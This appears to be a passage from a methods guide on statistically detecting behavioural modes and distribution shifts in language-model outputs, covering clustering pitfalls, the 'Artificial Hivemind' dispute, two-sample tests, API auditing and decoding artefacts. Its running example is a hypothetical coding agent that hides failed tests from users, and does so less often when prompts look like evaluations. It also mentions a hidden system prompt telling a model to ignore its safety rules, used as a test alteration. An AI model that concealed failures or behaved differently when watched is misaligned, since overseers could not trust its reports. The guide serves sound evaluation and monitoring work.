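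A judge model can instead read each response and label its behaviour, either from a fixed list or by adding labels as it goes. Anyone can check the labels against the text, and the judge can ignore differences in length or style that affect embeddings. However, the judge sets how fine the categories are, so it might group all refusals together or separate polite ones from curt ones. Its early labels can also influence how it labels later responses. The evaluator can reduce these problems by writing definitions, merging synonyms only after labelling is complete, and having a second reader label some responses without seeing the first labels.

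No representation can reveal a kind of response that never appeared in the samples. In Azizi's setting, if the sampled groups include the correct answer for only 40% of questions, any selection from those groups can include it for at most 40% of questions.

### What each clustering algorithm assumes

Clustering algorithms differ in what they count as a group:

| Algorithm | What counts as a group | What the analyst sets | Common failure |
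|---|---|---|---|
| k-means | Responses nearest to the same centre | Number of groups | Merges a small group with part of a large one |
| HDBSCAN | A dense region surrounded by a sparser one | Minimum group size | Discards small groups as noise |
| Von Mises–Fisher mixture | A round patch on a sphere, densest at its centre | Number of groups, often by BIC | Splits one irregular group into many |
| Spectral clustering | Responses with many links to one another and few to the rest | Number of neighbours each response links to | Gives an ambiguous number of groups |

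K-means searches for the centres that minimise the total squared distance from each response to its nearest centre. It works best when groups are round and similar in size and spread. Suppose the main behaviour produces 95% of scores and a rare one produces 5%, in bell curves of equal width whose centres are four standard deviations apart. With two groups, k-means puts the boundary only about 0.6 standard deviations from the main centre. The second group then contains 31% of the scores, because it includes more than a quarter of those from the main behaviour as well as those from the rare one.

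HDBSCAN does not need the number of groups in advance, and it can leave responses unassigned as noise. Its minimum group size matters for safety evaluations because it can hide rare modes. With 750 samples and a minimum of 15, a mode with 1% of the responses has only seven or eight members, so HDBSCAN cannot return it as a group. Evaluators should therefore read the responses labelled as noise.

A von Mises–Fisher mixture is the equivalent of a Gaussian mixture for unit vectors. Each component has a density proportional to exp(κ μ · x), where μ is its central direction and a larger κ makes it tighter. As with other mixtures, the analyst can fit the mixture with EM and choose the number of components by BIC. If a real group is long or curved, several round components will fit it better than one.

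Spectral clustering links each response to its k nearest neighbours and analyses the resulting network. A matrix called the graph Laplacian has one eigenvalue of zero for every completely separate piece of the network, and nearly separate pieces produce eigenvalues close to zero. The usual rule is to sort the eigenvalues from smallest to largest and estimate the number of clusters as the number of eigenvalues before the largest jump. With k set to 20, a group of 20 or fewer responses must have links outside itself, so it will not form a separate piece even if it is very distinct.

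### The "Artificial Hivemind" dispute

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, asked each of 25 language models 50 times for a metaphor about time. They embedded the 1,250 responses and plotted them in two dimensions with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most. They reported just two clusters, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver". This was the leading example in their study of 100 open-ended prompts. They found that models repeat both themselves and one another, and warned that this could make human thought more uniform.

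Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues re-tested the claim in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (September 2026). They drew 9,000 responses, 50 from each of 15 mostly newer models on each of 12 topics. They also analysed 2,150 time metaphors from 43 models, which Jiang and colleagues had shared with them. This set of models differs from the 25 used for the original plot.

#### The plot and the cluster counts

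Two dimensions captured only 25% to 41% of the variance for the 15 newer models, depending on the topic and the embedding, and 18% to 19% for the 43 original models. A two-dimensional plot can therefore hide groups that differ in other directions. But the low percentages do not rule out two clusters. If an embedding has 768 dimensions with equal, independent noise in each, and two equally large groups lie ten standard deviations apart, the groups hardly overlap, yet the direction that separates them captures only about 3% of the variance.

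Schaeffer and colleagues then ran three clustering methods on embeddings with 128 dimensions:

| Method | 15 newer models, range over 12 topics | 15 newer models, time only | 43 original models, time | Random sets of 15 original models, time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Von Mises–Fisher mixture with BIC | 22–41 | 31 | 42 | 16–18 |
| HDBSCAN, minimum size 15 | 6–17 | 11 | 5 | 2–3 |
| Spectral, 20 neighbours | 4–23 | 14 | 4 | 1–3 |

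Schaeffer and colleagues emphasise that nearly all reasonable settings give more than two clusters. The last column weakens that argument, because two of the three methods return between one and three clusters when the original data match the new data in sample size. On the full original set, HDBSCAN also returns two clusters with a minimum cluster size of 50. On the newer models' responses, raising that minimum from 5 to 50 reduces the median number of clusters from 32.5 to 4. The counts are better evidence that the methods disagree than of how many kinds of metaphor there are.

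The mixture's count also falls from 42 to 16–18 when the sample shrinks from 2,150 to 750. Some of the fall may come from having fewer models. As the previous section explained, components of the wrong shape would also make the count fall with a smaller sample.

#### What the metaphors compared time to

Labels provide more direct evidence about content. Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, read the text of almost every response and recorded what it compared time to. Schaeffer and colleagues labelled the first 15 by hand as examples. The main results were:

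| Time compared to | 15 newer models | 43 original models |
|---|---|---|
| River | 80.5% | 90.2% |
| Sculptor | 18.4% | 1.3% |
| Thief or pickpocket | 16.4% | 4.5% |
| Weaver or tapestry | 13.6% | 3.3% |

The shares for the newer models add up to more than 100% because a response can contain several metaphors. In both sets, river metaphors dominate, followed by a long tail of others. Weaving is the fourth most common metaphor among the newer models and the third among the original ones, so it is a poor candidate for a second main cluster.

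A separate model instance labelled 100 random responses from each set without seeing the existing labels. Its main label matched one of the original labels for all 100 of the newer responses and 96 of the older ones. Both sets of labels came from language models, so this agreement does not show that people would draw the same distinctions. How fine to make the labels is also a choice. A coarser scheme might count oceans and tides as rivers, for example. But river is so much more common than any other label that treating the small categories differently would hardly change the overall pattern.

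The effective number of metaphors is much more sensitive. It is 6.23 for the newer models, but 132 of their 750 responses listed several metaphors instead of giving one. Among the 617 responses that gave a single metaphor, river's share rises to 85.1% and the effective number falls to 1.86. For the original models, the effective number is 7.11, or 2.05 without one model that wrote long brainstorming lists. Two equally common metaphors would give exactly 2, but one dominant metaphor and a tail of rarer ones can give a value near 2 as well, so an evaluator should always report the largest category's share beside the effective number.

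Lists are arguably the clearest second kind of response in the newer data. All but one of the 132 lists contained an explicit cue, such as numbering, and none of the 617 single metaphors did. The lists mostly reflect differences between models, since three of Google's models gave them in 82% to 86% of samples and OpenAI's five models never did. Researchers could ignore this split when studying ideas about time, but not when studying how models interpret a request.

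Geometric clusters may not match any of these distinctions. The mixture found 31 clusters among the newer models' time metaphors, although four-fifths of the responses mentioned a river. There were 49 different points about time among those river metaphors, such as that no moment can be kept. The clusters may reflect these points, the wording, the length or the use of lists, and the only way to tell is to read the responses in each cluster.

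#### How similar is too similar?

Jiang and colleagues also measured similarity directly. For 79% of the combinations of model and prompt, the average cosine similarity among 50 responses was above 0.8. Random pairs of responses from the whole collection, which mostly answered different prompts, scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

Schaeffer and colleagues object that any two sensible answers to one prompt will be more alike than answers to unrelated prompts. They reproduced the low figure, with a median of about 0.11, and then compared responses to the same prompt that expressed different ideas, such as a river metaphor and a thief metaphor. The median similarity for these pairs was 0.70 when a judge model identified the ideas and 0.72 when clustering did. Much of the apparent convergence therefore comes from the responses sharing a prompt.

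Some convergence remains after this correction. Among pairs with different ideas, 20% had a cosine similarity above 0.8 when ideas were identified by the judge's labels, and 32% when they were identified by clustering. In Jiang and colleagues' data, 61% of all same-prompt pairs were above 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. Cosine similarity is only a moderate guide to whether two responses share an idea. A pair that shares an idea has a higher similarity than a pair that does not about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

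A related measure is similarly hard to interpret. Jiang and colleagues found that the 50 most similar responses to each prompt came from about eight of the 25 models on average. If each model had its own distinct answers, all 50 could come from one model. If the models were interchangeable, a random draw of 50 would include responses from about 22 models. Eight lies between these extremes, but nobody has measured the equivalent number for 25 genuinely different writers.

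Neither study included a usable human comparison, which is needed because people also compare time to a river. Davey and colleagues gave 23 models a different set of 390 open-ended prompts in 13 languages and compared the responses with volunteers' answers. Average similarity was 0.857 between two responses from the same model, 0.750 between responses from different models, and 0.657 between answers from two people. Responses from the same model were also more similar than answers from different people when measured with two other embeddings and by shared four-character sequences. The models wrote about four times as much as the volunteers, but the difference in similarity remained after Davey and colleagues cut every response to 500 characters.

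The comparison is limited because there were only about three human answers per prompt, and sampling one model repeatedly is not the same as asking several people. Comparing different models with different people is fairer, but Davey and colleagues did this with only one embedding. The models' answers were more alike than the people's in 12 languages, but the reverse was true in Basque. Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, found the same general pattern in fiction. Human readers and three automatic methods all rated stories by ten models as more similar to one another than human stories were.

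#### What survives of the original claim

There is good evidence that models concentrate on a few ideas, and often on the same ones. However, the claim that their time metaphors form two clusters is not well supported, and the comparison with unrelated prompts made the convergence look greater than it was. Time was also a favourable example, because it had the highest average similarity within models of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues fixed beforehand.

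Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis, including the split between rivers and weavers, may oversimplify creative expression, and that embedding similarity may miss some of the variation between responses. They leave open what causes the convergence, but conclude that developers need to preserve variety through training, because a sampling method meant to increase variety left most responses very similar. Schaeffer and colleagues object that the failure of one sampling method does not rule out other remedies, such as changing the prompt.

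Whether prompting could restore variety is still unclear. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, the most common idea fell from 48% to 34% of the responses the judge could classify. However, the share the judge could not classify roughly doubled, and the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly. Hatzel found that neither negative prompts, which tell a model what to avoid, nor changes in temperature made stories much more varied.

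### Why clusters need fresh data

An ordinary test for a difference between clusters, run on the same data that produced them, will almost always find one, even if no groups exist. Suppose 200 scores come from a single bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and k-means divides them near the middle. The averages of the two halves are about 1.6 apart, and the standard deviation within each half is only 0.6. A t-test gives a t of about 19, which would normally be overwhelming evidence of a difference. But the test assumes that the groups were fixed before anyone saw the scores, and k-means used the scores to separate the groups. A larger sample makes the false result look stronger, because t grows with the square root of the sample size.

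Embeddings add another problem because they have so many dimensions that even noise can appear to form two clusters. If you randomly split 200 vectors of pure noise with 768 dimensions into two equal groups, then measure each vector's position along the line between the groups' centres, the groups form separate peaks about 3.9 standard deviations apart. This happens because each vector shifts its own group's centre slightly towards itself, and these shifts add up over 768 dimensions. The effect is smaller in real embeddings, which vary in fewer independent directions, but a clustering algorithm increases it by searching for the best split instead of using a random one.

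#### A held-out sample

The most direct remedy is to test the clusters on new samples, as the section on planning recommends. Azizi uses one set of questions to choose the settings, a second to calibrate the method and a third to evaluate it. The settings can include the embedding and the similarity threshold.

New data do not help if the analyst repeats the same test. Suppose the first set suggests a boundary at a score of 5, and the analyst splits the new responses there and compares the average scores on each side. The responses above 5 will have the higher average whether or not there are two groups.

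A better test is to look for a gap between the two clusters. The analyst fixes the line between the two centres using the first set, finds where the new responses fall along it, and tests those positions for more than one peak, as described in the section on single scores. In the noise example, the new positions would form one peak. The analyst can also give a reader the written definitions and a batch of new responses, without the cluster assignments, and count how many responses the reader judges to fit both definitions or neither. Many such cases would suggest that the responses lie on a continuum or that a definition is poor.

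#### Selective inference

Selective inference uses all the data and corrects the p-value for the algorithm's choice of groups. It considers only hypothetical datasets that have no true difference between the groups and that the algorithm would have divided in the same way. The p-value is the share of these datasets with a difference at least as large as the observed one. In the bell-curve example, a difference of 1.6 standard deviations would be quite ordinary among them.

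Statisticians have derived such tests for k-means and for hierarchical clustering, which builds groups by repeatedly merging the closest ones. These tests usually assume normally distributed noise, which may not suit text embeddings. A significant result shows only that the clusters' true averages differ. The two halves of a continuum can also have different averages, so the analyst still needs to look for a gap between the clusters.

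#### Stability under resampling

The analyst can also cluster many random subsets of the responses and check whether the same responses stay together. The adjusted Rand index measures how closely two groupings agree. It is 1 if they are identical and averages 0 if they agree only by chance. A cluster that disappears in most subsets is a poor candidate for a behavioural mode, unless it is so small that many subsets contain only a few of its members.

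Stability is weaker evidence in favour of a cluster. If the responses form one long cloud, k-means will cut it across the middle in almost the same place every time, so the clusters will be very stable even though there is no gap between them.

#### Simulated data with no clusters

Clustering algorithms can return several groups from data that have none. An analyst can estimate how many to expect in that case by simulating data from a single multivariate normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as the real embeddings, then running the whole procedure on the simulated data, including the step that chooses the number of clusters. If the real responses give 31 clusters and the simulated data usually give between 25 and 35, the count is not evidence of separate modes.

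Text embeddings rarely follow a bell curve, so real responses could produce more clusters than the simulation for reasons unrelated to modes. It is therefore also useful to run the procedure on real responses already known to be of one kind. For the time metaphors, these could be one model's responses that compare time only to a river. If the procedure returned eight clusters, then differences in wording and detail alone could produce at least eight clusters.

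## Testing whether two sets of outputs differ

After defining a suspected mode in writing, an evaluator can look for what makes it more or less common. The evaluator collects samples under two conditions that differ in one respect, such as the prompt's wording, the date, the provider, or whether the prompt looks like a test. A distribution-shift test, which statisticians call a two-sample test, then checks whether both sets could have come from the same distribution.

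### Differences between conditions and modes within them

Testing whether two sets of outputs differ does not show how many modes either set has. A model that refuses in half of its samples under both conditions has two modes, but its outputs do not differ between conditions. The outputs can also differ when each set has only one mode, for example if the model always complies but writes longer answers in one condition. A significant result also doesn't show what changed. It could come from a rise in refusals from 20% to 40%, a new kind of response, or a small change in the wording of every response.

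To learn about a particular mode, the evaluator has to test its share of the outputs directly or read the responses that produced the difference. The condition that changes the share is also a clue to the cause. If the share depends on the provider, the difference may be a serving artefact. A harmful mode that appears less often when the prompt looks like a test could be more common in deployment than in evaluations.

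### A rare behaviour under two conditions

Suppose a coding agent hides a failed test from the user in 10 of 500 samples when the prompt mentions an evaluation, and in 30 of 500 when it does not. The standard test for two proportions is

z = (p̂₂ − p̂₁) / √[p̂(1 − p̂)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

where p̂₁ and p̂₂ are the two rates and p̂ is the rate in the pooled data, here 4%. The difference of 4 percentage points is about 3.2 standard errors (p ≈ 0.001). If the true rates are 2% and 6%, a test of this size at the 5% level will detect the difference about 90% of the time.

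The calculation assumes independent samples, so it suits 500 repetitions of one prompt. If the samples come from 50 prompts, with ten samples per prompt in each condition, the evaluator can compute the difference in rates for each prompt and randomly flip the signs of these differences over many rounds. The p-value is the share of rounds in which the average difference is at least as large as the observed one.

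A targeted test like this detects only what the evaluator defined. A general test on whole texts could reveal a change that nobody expected, but it is much less sensitive to a rare behaviour. If nothing else about the agent changed, the two distributions share 96% of their mass, and a general test has to detect the other 4% amid ordinary variation in wording.

### Maximum mean discrepancy

The most common general test for text uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares the similarity of samples within each set with the similarity between the sets. Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, give the formula

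MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

Here x and x′ are independent samples from one condition, y and y′ are independent samples from the other, and the kernel k measures the similarity of two samples. If both conditions have the same distribution, the three averages are equal and MMD² is zero. Some kernels, called characteristic kernels, make MMD² zero only in that case. With other kernels, MMD² can be zero even when the distributions differ.

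For example, suppose the first set has three refusals and one compliant response, and the second has one refusal and three compliant responses. Let k be 1 for two responses of the same kind and 0 otherwise. Half of the pairs within each set match, and 6 of the 16 pairs between the sets match, so the estimate of MMD² is 0.5 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.375 = 0.25.

A permutation test shows whether this could be chance:

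1. Compute MMD² for the real sets.
2. Pool all the samples, shuffle them and divide them into two new sets of the original sizes.
3. Compute MMD² for the new sets.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 B times. The p-value is (1 + the number of shuffles with an MMD² at least as large as the real one) / (1 + B).

Under the null, the condition labels are arbitrary, so the real division should look like any other. Eight samples can be divided in only 70 ways, and 34 of these give an MMD² of at least 0.25, so the p-value is about 0.49 and the example gives no evidence of a difference. When the data include several prompts, the labels should be shuffled only within each prompt, or differences between prompts will add noise.

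The formula also shows why MMD has trouble detecting changes in rare behaviours. If two conditions differ only in the share of responses that show one behaviour, MMD² equals the squared difference in shares multiplied by the MMD² between responses that all show the behaviour and responses that never do. For the coding agent, the shares differ by 0.04, so MMD² is 625 times smaller than it would be if the behaviour went from never appearing to always appearing. A kernel that compares only the coded behaviour, as in the example with refusals, removes the noise from wording, but the test can then detect only differences in that behaviour.

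The evaluator can find out what changed by using what Gretton and colleagues call the witness function. Its value for any text is proportional to the text's average similarity to the first set minus its average similarity to the second. The evaluator can then read the texts with very high or very low values, since these are the most typical of one set.

### Model Equality Testing

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) uses MMD to test whether companies that serve an open model are serving the version its developer released. The kernel compares only responses to the same prompt, and counts the positions at which both have the same token or character. The test needs only text from the service and from a reference model.

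They first tried the test on watermarked and quantised copies of five models, which continued passages from Wikipedia for up to 50 tokens. Quantisation stores a model's weights less precisely to save money. With 25 prompts and an average of ten samples per prompt, the median power was 77.4%. The test could also use a model's Wikipedia continuations to detect that it had been fine-tuned on computer code, so a change aimed at one kind of task can show up in another.

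In the summer of 2024, they tested 31 endpoints (a model as served by one company) from nine companies, all offering versions of Meta's Llama. To allow for ordinary differences in precision, they flagged an endpoint only if it differed from both the full-precision and the 16-bit model. They flagged 11, and each audit cost less than $1. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and their responses seemed less varied than the original model's. That description came from reading samples, because the test can't show whether responses have become more or less varied.

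*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) describes a similar audit of companies that resell access to closed models, with the official service as the reference. Outputs that one reseller sold as GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini differed from the official ones on mathematics and science questions. According to the paper, passing the test does not certify a reseller, because it covers only the sampled prompts.

Comparing texts position by position can also make a trivial difference look large. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, found that the MMD test flagged a Mistral model on one service in all 500 trials. They traced this to a missing space at the start of each response, which shifted every later character by one position. When they restored the space, the test flagged the model in 21% of trials.

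### Testing the effect of a change in the prompt

*Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) presents a test for the effect of any change to a prompt or model. The test embeds equal numbers of samples from before and after the change, then compares the distribution of cosine similarities within the original set with the distribution of similarities between the two sets. The difference between these distributions is the effect size, and shuffling the responses gives a p-value.

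In one experiment, nine models were asked a medical question with and without an instruction to play a role. For GPT-4, none of the four medical roles had a significant effect, while "comedian" and "NeurIPS reviewer" (a reviewer for an AI conference) did. The effect size is hard to interpret without the p-value. It was 0.22 for the doctor role, which was indistinguishable from chance, and 0.32 for the comedian role, which was significant.

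The method ignores similarities within the changed set, so it can miss the loss of a mode. Suppose a model refuses in half of its samples with the original prompt and never with the new one, and refusals resemble one another about as much as compliant responses do. Two samples are then of the same kind half of the time, whether both come from the original set or one comes from each set. The two distributions of similarities are identical, so the test will usually miss this change. MMD would detect it because it includes pairs within the changed set, which are all of the same kind. Running Rauba and colleagues' test again with the two sets swapped would also detect it.

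### Training a classifier to tell the sets apart

Instead of choosing a kernel, an evaluator can let a classifier learn what distinguishes the two sets. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, set out the procedure:

1. Label every sample with its condition.
2. Shuffle the samples and set some of them aside.
3. Train a classifier on the rest to predict the condition.
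4. Measure its accuracy on the samples set aside.
5. Compare the accuracy with the 50% expected by chance if the sets are equally large.

Like MMD, the test needs only text, and it detects broad differences well. With 138 to 394 held-out examples, a small neural network distinguished papers in one machine-learning subfield from papers in another in practically every trial, while the power of the standard MMD test ranged from 88% to 100%.

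The test can do badly when the behaviour is rare, as the coding agent example shows. If the evaluator holds out 500 of the 1,000 samples, the classifier's accuracy on them must exceed about 53.7% to be significant at the 5% level. Even the best possible classifier, which assigns every hidden failure to one condition and everything else to the other, would average only 52%. Lopez-Paz and Oquab's formula gives a power of about 23%, compared with 90% for the targeted test on all the samples. Reaching 90% would take more than 5,000 held-out samples.

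*Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) lists two general weaknesses of classifier tests: they cannot use the whole sample for the final comparison, and counting right and wrong answers discards information. Comparing the classifier's numerical scores recovers some of that information. The scores are also useful for exploration, since the held-out responses that the classifier most confidently assigns to one set may share a behaviour. The evaluator can then define that behaviour and test how often it occurs in new samples.

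A nearest-neighbour test needs no training. *ASK-NN* (Zakharov, Oblovatny and Zaytsev, 2026) proposes a version that counts how often the nearest neighbours of a reference sample also come from the reference set. This version takes less computing time than MMD for large samples, but it depends on the embedding, as clustering does.

### Ranking responses against a reference model

The rank-based uniformity test that Zhu and colleagues designed needs only one response per prompt from the service under test. In return, the evaluator must have a local copy of the reference model and its token probabilities. For each prompt, the local model generates 100 responses. The evaluator scores every response by how far down the local model's list of likely next tokens its tokens came, and computes a rank for the response from the service:

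r = (number of local scores below it + U × number of ties) / 100

where U is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If 73 local scores are lower and none are equal, r is 0.73. When the service runs the same model, the ranks from many prompts should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. If it produces many responses that the local model finds unlikely, they will pile up near 1. A standard test for uniformity, the Cramér–von Mises test, checks for any such departure.

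Zhu and colleagues also tested mixtures, in which only some of the responses came from an altered model. They averaged each test's power over all shares of altered responses from 0% to 100%. When the alteration was a hidden system prompt telling the model to ignore its safety rules, their test averaged 0.86 to 0.90, compared with 0.75 to 0.82 for MMD. With averages this high, low power is possible mainly at small shares, which are the ones that matter for detecting a rare mode. Neither test reliably detected 8-bit quantisation.

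Because each prompt contributes one response, the ranks cannot show whether a prompt has one mode or two. The test could also miss a new mode whose responses score about the same as the old ones.

An evaluator who knows the random seed can check a service more strictly. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reruns the model with the same seed and compares the responses token by token. Normally, more than 98% of the tokens match, and the method detected 4-bit quantisation almost perfectly from 300 tokens. This comparison verifies that the service ran the model correctly, regardless of which modes the model has.

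### Log-probabilities and single tokens

Some services return the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens along with the text. These carry much more information than the sampled token alone. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) repeatedly send the prompt "x" and request one output token. They average each token's log-probability in an earlier and a later set of requests, take the mean absolute difference across tokens, and compute a p-value with a permutation test.

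An experiment on 290 slightly altered versions of five small models compared log-probability tracking with Model Equality Testing. The measure was the chance that an altered model would score higher than an unaltered one, which is 0.5 for guessing. Log-probability tracking reached 0.915 and Model Equality Testing 0.670. At the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, hourly checks for a year would cost $0.14 with log-probability tracking and $146 with Model Equality Testing. The main limitation of log-probability tracking is access, since only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log-probabilities.

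A change in the response to "x" does not show which behaviour changed. To check for a suspected mode, the evaluator could request log-probabilities for the risky prompt itself. If refusals nearly always begin with the same token and other responses never do, that token's probability is a direct estimate of the refusal rate.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that uses few tokens and works on services that return only text. It relies on border inputs, which are prompts for which the two most likely first tokens are almost exactly tied. At a temperature of 1, a change that raises one token's log-odds by 0.05 would raise its probability only from 50% to 51%. At a temperature of 0.01, the same change would raise it to 99%. At very low temperatures, a border input therefore gives two different first tokens, but usually only one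 after even a slight change to the model. The two tokens are modes only in a statistical sense. At temperature 0, they alternate only because of rounding and server load.

At least one border input turned up on 78% of 131 endpoints. In a separate trial, Chauvin and colleagues monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days. For each of up to five prompts, they compared three new samples a day with 50 earlier ones. Three samples are so few that, if two tokens are equally likely, all three will agree 25% of the time even when nothing has changed, although the chance of this on all five prompts is only 0.1%. They therefore counted only changes that lasted at least four days, and found eight. One matched a public notice that the provider had replaced the model.

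The main tests need the following access:

| Test | What the service must provide | What else the evaluator needs |
|---|---|---|
| Share of a defined behaviour | Full responses | A fixed definition and reliable labels |
| MMD | Full responses | A suitable kernel |
| Classifier | Full responses | Enough samples for both training and testing |
| Rank-based uniformity | One response per prompt | A local reference model with token probabilities |
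| Log-probability tracking | Log-probabilities of the first token | Earlier results for comparison |
| Border inputs | The first token at a very low temperature | A search for suitable prompts |

### Many comparisons

As with tests for multiple peaks, comparing many conditions or trying several kernels raises the false-alarm rate. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. The coding agent's p-value of about 0.001 would still be significant after correcting for 20 comparisons, where the threshold is 0.0025, but not for 100, where it is 0.0005.

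Rauba and colleagues recommend this correction, which would greatly reduce the number of significant results in their own paper. With eight roles and nine models, they made 72 comparisons, and 18 had a p-value below 0.05. About four would be expected by chance. The corrected threshold is 0.0007, and only two of the 18 p-values were below 0.001, so at most two results would remain significant.

Permutation tests need more shuffles when the significance threshold is low. With B shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(1 + B). A threshold of 0.0005 therefore requires at least 1,999 shuffles, and the usual 1,000 cannot give a significant result.

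### Repeated looks over time

Monitoring a model over time increases the number of comparisons. A daily test on new data at the 5% level has a 79% chance of at least one false alarm within 30 days. Retesting a dataset as it grows causes a milder version of the same problem, with about a 19% chance of a false alarm after ten equally spaced looks.

Chauvin and colleagues tracked log-probabilities on 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months. A 5% test at each of the about 1.7 million responses would have produced around 85,000 false alarms. They instead compared each set of 24 responses with the 24 before it, and reported a change only if the difference was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and also large in absolute terms. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. No provider confirmed any of them, so the rule's error rate is unknown.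 Comparing neighbouring periods can also miss a slow drift, which a comparison with a fixed earlier set would eventually reveal.

A sequential test controls the false-alarm rate however often the evaluator checks the results. Suppose the coding agent normally hides failures in 2% of samples, and the evaluator wants to detect a rise to 6%. The evaluator starts with a score of 1. Each sample with a hidden failure multiplies the score by 0.06/0.02, or 3, and each sample without one multiplies it by 0.94/0.98, or about 0.96. The alarm goes off if the score reaches 20. If the true rate is still 2% or lower, the chance of the alarm ever going off is at most 1 in 20. If the rate has risen to 6%, the average number of samples needed to trigger the alarm is between 112 and 153.

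The guarantee depends on the baseline. Ten hidden failures in 500 samples are compatible with a true rate of about 1% to 3.7%, so calculating the multipliers from the top of that range is safer.

Chauvin and colleagues mention another option, the CUSUM control chart. It adds up the logarithms of the same multipliers but resets the total to zero whenever it turns negative, so a long period without the behaviour cannot delay the alarm. But a CUSUM chart will always give a false alarm eventually, so the analyst chooses a threshold that makes false alarms acceptably rare.

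### Detectable and important shifts

With enough data, even a trivial difference is statistically significant. If the coding agent hid failures in 2.00% of a million samples in one condition and 2.06% of a million in the other, z would be about 3.0, almost the same as for 2% and 6% with 500 samples each. The evaluator should therefore decide beforehand what size of difference would matter, and report the difference with an interval. In the 500-sample example, the difference is 4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 1.6 to 6.4.

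General measures of distance are a poor guide to how much a difference matters. Gao and colleagues compared the MMD between endpoints with their difference in accuracy on programming tasks and found only a moderate relationship (R² = 0.39). Some pairs of endpoints were far apart in MMD although both failed nearly every task, because they failed in different ways. Log-probability tracking can detect a single step of fine-tuning, even though that step may not noticeably change behaviour.

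Whether a shift is important also depends on what the evaluator wants to know. In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested models whose weights were unchanged but which had been given an extra system prompt, as providers often do. Model Equality Testing reported a difference in 67% of cases and the rank-based test in 53%. Wang and colleagues' own test, which applies MMD to the model's choice among equivalent tools, such as competing email services, reported one in only 7%. They count every reported difference as a false alarm because they want to know whether the provider has substituted another model. A safety evaluator might disagree, since an added system prompt could change how often a harmful mode appears.

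A non-significant result also needs careful interpretation. If the coding agent had hidden failures in 10 of 500 samples under each condition, the estimated difference would be zero, but the 95% confidence interval would extend 1.7 percentage points in either direction. The rate could still be almost twice as high in one condition as in the other.

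## Ruling out artefacts of decoding, serving and scoring

The tests so far can show that responses fall into distinct kinds, or that the share of one kind differs between conditions, but not that the model is responsible. Decoding settings, servers, the product built around the model, the judge model and the evaluator's own pooling of data can each produce an apparent mode. To find the cause, the evaluator changes one of these, keeps the rest fixed and sees whether the mode changes too. The checks below follow the path of a response from model to dataset, but it is easier to begin with scoring and pooling, which need no new samples.

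### Temperature and top-p

Suppose a single token decides between two behaviours, with probabilities of 90% and 10%. Temperature T raises the odds to the power 1/T. At a temperature of 0.5, odds of 9 to 1 become 81 to 1, and the rarer behaviour falls to 1.2% of samples. At a temperature of 2, the odds become 3 to 1, and the rarer behaviour rises to 25%. Top-p at 0.9, applied to the original probabilities, removes the rarer behaviour because the more likely token reaches the threshold alone.

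This formula fails when the choice is spread over many tokens. In each row below, a behaviour has a 10% share at a temperature of 1:

| How the behaviour begins | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token at 10%, against one at 90% | 1.2% | 10% | 25% |
| A chance of about 1% at each of ten points in the response | 0.1% | 10% | 62% |
| One token at 10%, against 18 others at 5% each | 18% | 10% | 7% |

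In the second row, temperature acts ten times, so its effect is much stronger. Any top-p threshold up to 0.98 would also remove this behaviour, although it occurs in a tenth of samples. In the third row, lowering the temperature makes the behaviour more common, and at temperature 0 it would be the only one left. This is because its opening token is the most likely one, even though the alternatives together have 90% of the probability.

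Applying the formula to the probabilities of whole responses doesn't work either. *Power-SMC* (2026) explains that temperature rescales the probabilities at every token, not once over complete responses. With α = 1/T, rescaling complete responses would give the next token v, after the text h, a probability proportional to

p(v | h)ᵅ × Σᵤ p(u | h, v)ᵅ

where the sum covers every possible continuation u. As *Explore Broadly, Reason Sharply* (2026) shows, ordinary temperature keeps the first factor and omits the sum. Suppose two opening tokens are equally likely, one leading to a single fixed refusal and the other to 100 equally likely answers. At a temperature of 0.5, the software still produces 50% refusals, but the calculation from whole responses predicts 99%.

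Lowering the temperature does not guarantee less variety. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) gives a two-token counterexample in which lowering the temperature from 0.5 to 0.125 raises the entropy from 1.52 to 1.55 bits, because the lower temperature makes a first token more likely that leaves the second one uncertain.

Top-p tends to cause more abrupt changes than temperature. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) proves that a temperature above zero, applied to whole responses, changes their probabilities but never makes a possible response impossible. Applying temperature token by token also keeps every response possible, but top-p removes some. In the 90% and 10% example, if the software applies temperature before top-p, raising the temperature from 1 to 1.05 lowers the likelier token's probability to just below the 0.9 threshold. The rarer behaviour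 then jumps from 0% to 11% of samples.

Top-p sampling can also create a gap between two modes. Suppose the opening token leads to refusal with probability 50%, to full help with 42% and to partial help with 8%. A threshold of 0.9 discards partial help and leaves only refusal and full help.

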